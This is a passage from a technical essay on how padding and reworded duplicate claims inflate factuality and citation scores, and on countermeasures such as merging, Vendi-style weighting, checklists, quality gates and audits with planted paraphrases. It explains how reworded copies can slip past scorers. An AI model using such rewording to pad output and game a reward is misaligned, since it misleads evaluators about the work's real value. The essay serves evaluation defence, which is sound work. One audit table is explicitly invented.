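*DeepResearch Bench II*, the successor to Du and colleagues' benchmark, drops the citation count. Shi and colleagues say it instead uses a score called InfoRecall, which checks a report against detailed criteria for the facts and evidence it should contain. Once a report has met a criterion, repeating the fact or adding another source presumably earns it nothing more.

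Effective citations and InfoRecall are only loosely related. With GPT-4.1, DualGraph's network raised effective citations by 21%, from 62.96 to 76.33, but raised InfoRecall by only 6%, from 32.18 to 34.21. Grok's search agent had an InfoRecall of 32.08, almost the same as DualGraph without the network, but averaged 7.28 effective citations. Redundant citations could explain these gaps, but so could new facts that the criteria don't mention, or an agent that states many facts and cites few. The two scores also come from different sets of tasks.

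Neither benchmark scores redundancy separately, nor do the other two that Shi and colleagues use. In one of those, DeepResearchGym, a judge gives each report separate ratings for clarity, depth, balance, breadth, support and insight. A padded report might lose points for clarity, but the breadth rating is little help in detecting repetition because it is near its maximum. DualGraph with GPT-4.1 scored 99.95 out of 100 for breadth without its network and 99.98 with it.

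A separate redundancy score could measure the share of supported statements that repeat a fact already in the report. Suppose a report states 20 facts and then restates each one with another source, for 40 effective citations. If the scoring method perfectly merged statements of the same fact across sources, the report's redundancy would be 50%, and a reader could tell it apart from a report with 40 different facts.

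But the redundancy score would depend on the same merging step as a distinct count. If the agent rewords the 20 repeats and merging misses them all, the report appears to contain 40 distinct facts and its redundancy falls to zero. Publishing both numbers therefore exposes only the repeats that merging catches, since each one it misses improves both numbers.

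## Countermeasures and the evidence for them

An evaluator can merge reworded duplicates more thoroughly, give similar units only partial credit, score responses against its own list, or add checks on quality, length and redundancy.

| Response | What it blocks | What still gets through | Cost to honest output | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging in stages | Ordinary paraphrases, recombined facts | Rewordings chosen because the method misses them | Distinct facts in similar wording merge | *Core*'s padding test, which used fixed text |
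| Similarity-weighted counts | Copies with similar embeddings | Copies with dissimilar embeddings | Distinct facts in similar wording earn little | Tests with exact duplicates |
| Units fixed by the evaluator | Repeats of a listed item, however worded | Repeats in any part of the score outside the list | Correct content missing from the list earns nothing | Better factuality scores after training, but no test of repetition |
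| Gates, length limits and penalties | Poor, overlong or obviously repetitive text | Well-written copies of moderate length | Thorough answers can lose credit | Ablations, which remove one component at a time |

### Merging in stages

A thorough merging step splits every sentence into facts at the same level of detail, then compares those facts across the whole response. This exposes copies hidden by added details or recombination. To reduce the number of calls to a judge, the step can use embeddings to select likely matches. If the judge compares each of 23 claims with only its five nearest neighbours, it checks at most 115 pairs instead of 253.

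Each stage can miss copies. If retrieval misses 5% and the judge misses 8% of the rest, 12.6% go undetected. Retrieving a fixed number of neighbours can also keep copies from being compared. Suppose a scored party writes thirty copies of one claim, in five clumps of six nearly identical sentences. If the program retrieves only the five nearest neighbours of each copy, it finds only the others in the same clump. The judge then never compares copies from different clumps, and the program counts five units instead of one. The evaluator can fix this by taking one claim from each group and searching again until no more groups merge.

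The right similarity cut-off depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In *DECOMPOSERL*, Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026) used two cosine-similarity cut-offs when they built training data for a model that verifies claims by asking itself questions. They reduced about 155,000 claims to 5,464, partly by removing duplicates. The first pass used MinHash, which quickly estimates how many text fragments two claims share, with a cut-off of 0.7. Because MinHash misses paraphrases, they then compared embeddings. Within the training data, they kept the first claim and removed later ones with a cosine similarity of 0.70 or more to it, to keep the training set varied. When they compared training claims with the test data, they used a higher cut-off of 0.90 to preserve the distribution of the held-out data.

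Wrongly dropping a training claim does little harm when there are 155,000 to choose from. In a factuality score, a false merge removes a unit from an honest writer's count, and claims that differ only in a date can easily exceed the 0.70 threshold. An evaluator could still use that threshold to select pairs for a judge, which can reject the false matches. The filter was a sensible choice for *DECOMPOSERL*, but its use there isn't evidence that it withstands an attack, because the claims came from existing datasets whose writers had no reason to evade it.

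### Similarity-weighted counts

Merging forces a yes-or-no decision on every pair. A similarity-weighted count avoids this by letting a near-copy count as a fraction of a unit. The best-known example comes from Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, who adapted it from measures of biodiversity. For n items, let K be the matrix of their pairwise similarities, with 1 for each item's similarity to itself. If λ₁ to λₙ are the eigenvalues of K/n, which add up to 1, the score is

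VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ).

If the items have nothing in common, every eigenvalue is 1/n and the score is n. If they are all identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0 and the score is 1. The order of the items does not affect the score.

If a response contains ten copies of one item and every pair has similarity 0.9, the eigenvalues are 0.91 once and 0.01 nine times, and the Vendi Score counts the copies as about 1.65 items. If rewording lowers the similarity to 0.6, the eigenvalues are 0.64 once and 0.04 nine times, and the count rises to about 4.24. A merging rule with a threshold of 0.95 would count ten items in both cases. The Vendi Score reduces the gain from rewording, but it still rises as the copies become less similar.

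*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the measure to a family of scores with different orders. The original score has order 1. The order-2 score is 1/Σλᵢ², which gives more weight to the largest eigenvalues and so to the dominant group of similar items.

| Number of copies | Similarity 0.9, order 1 | Similarity 0.9, order 2 | Similarity 0.6, order 1 | Similarity 0.6, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
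| 10 | 1.65 | 1.21 | 4.24 | 2.36 |
| 100 | 2.18 | 1.23 | 12.1 | 2.73 |
| 1,000 | 2.76 | 1.23 | 31.0 | 2.77 |

At order 1, the score keeps growing with the number of copies. At order 2, it can't exceed 1/s², where s is the similarity between copies, so any number of copies with similarity 0.6 would count as less than 2.78 items. But the same cap applies to honest output. If every pair of distinct facts has similarity 0.5, the score can't exceed 4, however many facts there are.

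Neither order measures whether two similar sentences state the same fact. Hoche and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.91 between contradictory answers. Ten different facts with that similarity would score 1.58 at order 1, less than ten reworded copies of one fact with a similarity of 0.9.

Copies can also lower the score. Suppose a response makes five claims that have nothing in common, for a score of 5. Adding nine rewordings of one claim lowers the score to 3.9 if the ten versions have a similarity of 0.9, because one topic now dominates. If their similarity is only 0.6, the score rises to 7.6, so looser rewording would still inflate it.

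The evaluator's choices also affect the result. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), a study of "vibe coding" (building software by instructing an AI model), measured the variety of 73 website designs. The order-2 score was 12.0. Sorting the sites into six types, with unclassified sites kept separate, gave an effective number of 6.0 or 8.0, depending on the formula. Comparing only the top part of each page raised the order-2 score to 16.3. These numbers are useful for comparing sets under one fixed procedure, but they aren't counts of distinct designs.

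### What should happen when an item is duplicated

Several papers start from axioms, conditions that any diversity measure should meet. One of these, often called the twin property, requires that adding an exact duplicate leave the score unchanged. *An axiomatic approach to diversity* (2011) includes it in its first axiom, which also requires that any new element raise the score. The paper constructs measures that satisfy this and three other axioms, then shows that these measures can still give counterintuitive results, so it adds a fifth axiom.

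*Metric Space Magnitude for Evaluating the Diversity of Latent Representations* (2023) tested the twin property, which requires that exact duplicates leave a diversity score unchanged, by adding more and more of them to a dataset. The Vendi Score, average similarity and two other measures changed. The paper's own measure, based on the effective number of points in a space, stayed constant. *PLDiv* (2026), which measures the distances at which points join into larger clusters, also satisfies the property.

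The Vendi Score fails because it depends on how often each item occurs. Two unrelated items, A and B, score 2. A second copy of A lowers the score to 1.89, and two more copies of A lower it to 1.65. Adding a copy of B raises it back to 1.89, because the items are more evenly balanced. So exact duplicates can raise the score, but never above the number of distinct items. Friedman and Dieng do prove that replacing two identical items with one that carries their combined weight leaves the score unchanged.

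*Measuring Diversity* (2024) uses a weaker condition for collections of a fixed size, requiring that a duplicate add less to the score than a unique item would. Average distance fails this condition and can even be highest for a collection full of duplicates. Another axiom in the paper requires the score to rise whenever the distance between two items grows and the other distances stay the same.

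That last requirement is reasonable for diversity in general, but it rewards rewording. If a copy's embedding moves away from the original and everything else stays in place, a measure that satisfies the axiom must give a higher score. The 2011 axiom has the same effect, since it counts a reworded copy at any distance above zero as a new element. These axioms apply to distances, and the problem is whether the distances reflect meaning.

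PLDiv shows how little the twin property protects against reworded copies. Its simplest version has an upper limit of (n − 1)c²/4, where c is the greatest distance between any two of the n points. Points that are all the same distance apart reach this limit. Using straight-line distances between vectors of length 1, ten copies with pairwise cosine similarity 0.9 would score 0.45, nearly as much as two unrelated items with perpendicular vectors, which score 0.5. A thousand such copies would score about 50, as much as 101 unrelated items, although a thousand exact duplicates would score zero. *PLDiv* describes the axioms as consistency criteria, not guarantees that a measure works in practice.

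### Lists that the evaluator writes

An evaluator can list the units to be counted in advance, as *DeepResearch Bench II* does, instead of counting whatever units a response contains. If each listed unit earns credit only once, the evaluator doesn't need to recognise when a response repeats one in different words.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, used this design to train models for factuality. They sampled eight responses to each question from the untrained model, extracted the claims and checked them against Wikipedia. They then removed duplicates and unimportant items from the supported claims to make a checklist. During training, each item gets one of three labels: the response is consistent with it, contradicts it or leaves it out. The recall reward is

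consistent / (consistent + contradictory + missing).

A response that covers six of the twelve items on a checklist scores 0.5, even if it restates one of them thirty times. Duplicate items on the checklist also need merging, because a fact listed twice would earn credit twice. This merging happens before training, when nothing yet rewards disguising copies, and an evaluator can inspect a fixed list by hand.

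The complete reward is less secure against repetition. A checklist can't penalise false claims about matters it doesn't cover, so Li and colleagues add a truthfulness reward, which is the average score that a separate model gives to all the claims in a response. Suppose five claims score 0.9 and five score 0.3, for an average of 0.6. Adding ten copies of a claim that scores 0.9 would raise the average to 0.75. A variant scores only claims that the checklist doesn't cover, which removes the gain from repeating listed facts but leaves the gain from safe claims outside the list. The reward also includes a length penalty, which may offset some of the gain.

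The experiments show why the checklist rewards need to be combined with a truthfulness reward. On LongWiki, a benchmark of long factual answers, a 14-billion-parameter model trained only on the checklist rewards had recall of 0.678 and precision of 0.424. Training only on the truthfulness reward gave recall of 0.369 and precision of 0.724. The preferred combination of the two gave recall of 0.681 and precision of 0.552.

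Comparing the checklist method with a reward that includes the number of claims is more relevant to padding. When training started from another version of the model, the checklist method had a higher F1 score on LongWiki (0.651 against 0.610) and scored about the same on two other benchmarks. On one of those two, a judge preferred the checklist method's answers to the starting model's 79.3% of the time, compared with 70.3% for the count-based reward. Less padding could explain that difference, but so could better writing or more relevant facts, and none of these measures counts repeats.

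Fixed categories can also keep reworded repeats from counting as distinct when the items being counted aren't facts. In tests of AI agents, *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) counts distinct combinations of consequence, method and environment alongside the success rate.

The main objection to lists is that they miss valid content nobody expected. A biography may contain an important fact that whoever wrote the checklist didn't know, and a test of creative writing can't list every good story. Li and colleagues' checklist contains only what the untrained model already said, and they acknowledge that their method isn't meant to teach new facts.

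An evaluator who scores responses against a list of facts can also give limited credit for facts not on the list. With twenty listed facts and credit for up to three others, reworded copies could earn at most three of the 23 available points. The cap would undervalue a response with ten important discoveries, so a person could review unlisted content separately and add anything new to the list used to score every system. This review takes time, but it prevents errors in automatic merging from changing the credit a discovery receives.

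A method that Roy Dipta and colleagues used to select training data suggests a compromise between lists and similarity scores. It gives a selected set S the value

f(S) = Σ max sim(i, j),

where i runs over every claim in a reference collection and the maximum is over the claims j in S. If an evaluator fixed the reference collection, a response would earn credit for its closest match to each reference claim. A copy would raise the score only by matching some reference claim more closely than the original did, and the score could never exceed the size of the collection. Roy Dipta and colleagues used the formula to choose varied examples, though, and did not test it as a score.

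### Gates, length limits and redundancy penalties

A quality gate gives credit for difference only if a response is good enough. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, provide the clearest ablation. They trained a model on maths problems with a bonus for responses that differed from others to the same problem, and compared four ways of giving it:

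- When all responses could earn the bonus, they became much longer and test accuracy fell sharply.
- When only wrong responses could earn it, the same thing happened.
- A length penalty on the first version stopped the growth in length, but accuracy stayed poor.
- When only correct responses could earn it, training worked well.

Controlling length removed one symptom but did not fix the reward. According to a theorem in the paper, the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. But over a whole response the bonus adds up to the diversity of the finished text, so it can still change which of two responses scores higher. The ablation is therefore a better guide than the theorem to what happens in training.

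The gate doesn't stop a model from rewording a correct solution. One of Hu and colleagues' two measures is based on shared word sequences, so the same solution in new words earns a larger bonus. The other is the share of a response's formulas that appear in none of the other responses. Rewording the prose doesn't affect that share, although rearranging an equation might. Average accuracy on six maths benchmarks was 43.0 with the formula measure, 42.3 with the text measure and 40.7 for a baseline without the bonus. Hu and colleagues also report that a judge ranked their method's solutions best in 76.4% of cases, and they conclude that the differences aren't superficial. But the judge rated quality, and a reworded copy of another solution can rate highly if it is well written.

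*Forty Shades of Blue* compared its quality gate with a reward that adds quality and diversity. With a diversity weight of 1, the additive reward increased diversity only modestly. Weights of 10 and 100 increased it much more, but they reduced the model's general ability when it answered under its numbered roles. A gate avoids this trade-off because extra diversity can't make up for failing on quality.

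The diversity part of that reward is half of one minus the cosine similarity to the nearest other answer. An exact copy earns 0, a copy at similarity 0.9 earns 0.05, and an unrelated answer, with a perpendicular vector, earns 0.5. If rewording lowers a copy's similarity to 0.6, the copy earns 0.2, or 40% of what the unrelated answer earns. A good paraphrase can also pass the quality gate, so nothing in this part of the design filters it out.

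Comparing an output with its nearest earlier outputs is still better than averaging over all of them. Hong and colleagues compare each attack with every earlier one, which barely penalises one more copy, so *DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses only the k most similar earlier outputs. If an exact copy has one match in the history and similarity 0.3 to everything else, its average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours is 0.37. Once the history contains ten copies, that average reaches 1. Reworded copies would raise the average less.

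### Penalising units that add nothing

Roy Dipta and colleagues' claim-verification model breaks each claim into questions, and three of its rewards discourage unnecessary ones. The first depends on the number of questions. If a reference answer uses four, the model gets the full reward for four, half for six and none for eight. This limits repetition without comparing wording, but it also penalises asking eight questions when all eight are useful.

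The second penalises each question for its similarity to the closest earlier one, then divides the total by the number of questions. If there are four questions and each after the first has a similarity of 0.5 to its closest earlier question, the penalty is 0.375. Adding a different question with a similarity of 0.5 would raise it to 0.40, while adding a copy with a similarity of 0.9 would raise it to 0.48. Rewording the copy to bring its similarity down to 0.6 lowers the penalty to 0.42, which removes most of the extra penalty for repeating a question.

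The third reward measures whether each question is needed for a correct verdict, rather than how similar the questions are. A judge reaches a verdict from all the answers, then again with each answer left out in turn. A question earns 1 if the verdict is right only when its answer is included, 0.5 if the verdict is right either way, and −1 if its answer turns a right verdict into a wrong one. The lowest score in the set becomes the reward for the whole set. If a necessary question has a copy, removing either one leaves the verdict right, so both count as redundant and the reward drops from 1 to 0.5. Rewording the copy doesn't prevent this as long as the judge understands both versions.

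This test also penalises useful confirmation, because two independent pieces of evidence that each refute a claim make one another unnecessary, just as copies do. The test needs a task with a known correct verdict, which writing a biography doesn't have. An evaluator could adapt it by asking whether a reader could still answer a fixed set of questions without one of the statements, but the result would then depend on those questions.

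Relevance ratings are a simpler alternative, but Roy Dipta and colleagues found them almost useless here. When they asked a judge to rate how relevant each question was, nearly every question got about 0.9, including tangential ones and some that led to the wrong verdict.

### An audit with planted copies

An evaluator can measure how well any of these defences works by adding text whose content is already known. The duplicate test in *Metric Space Magnitude* is a simple model for this, but a test of merging needs reworded copies, and it also needs new facts to measure false merges:

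1. Choose typical responses and have people group their units by meaning.
2. Make one version of each response with added paraphrases of a claim it already contains, and another with added facts that are new but similar in wording to existing ones. People, not the merging method, should confirm which is which.
3. Run every version through the complete pipeline, including extraction. Record how many copies count as new units, how many new facts fail to count, and how the final score changes.
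4. Fix the merging method and its settings, then have someone who knows them write new paraphrases that it fails to merge.
5. Have people check that these paraphrases keep the original meaning, and run the pipeline again.

The table shows an invented result for a response with five true and five false claims.

| Version | Correct number of units | Units counted | Correct precision | Reported precision |
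|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| Ten ordinary paraphrases of a true claim added | 10 | 12 | 50% | 58% |
| Ten new true facts added | 20 | 17 | 75% | 71% |
| Ten paraphrases written against the fixed method added | 10 | 18 | 50% | 72% |

Two of the ten ordinary paraphrases survive merging, as do eight of those written to evade the method. Because the method also makes three false merges, a response full of these evasive paraphrases scores higher than one with ten new facts, which neither error rate would reveal on its own.

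The new paraphrases must be created after the method is fixed. Otherwise, an evaluator can adjust a threshold until it catches the particular copies in the test. Each later change to the encoder, the judge or the judge's instructions requires another set of paraphrases. The audit should also vary the number of copies and their position in the response.

Small audits can be misleading. If none of 100 planted copies goes undetected, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%. With 15 misses in 300 copies, the plausible range is roughly 3% to 8%. Both estimates assume the copies are independent, so thirty rewordings of one sentence provide much less evidence than one rewording each of thirty different sentences.

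Results on paraphrases written to defeat the method also depend on effort. A writer who submits ten attempts will find fewer gaps than a program that tries ten thousand, so an evaluator should publish the number of attempts, what the writer knew about the method and whether the writer could see the scores.
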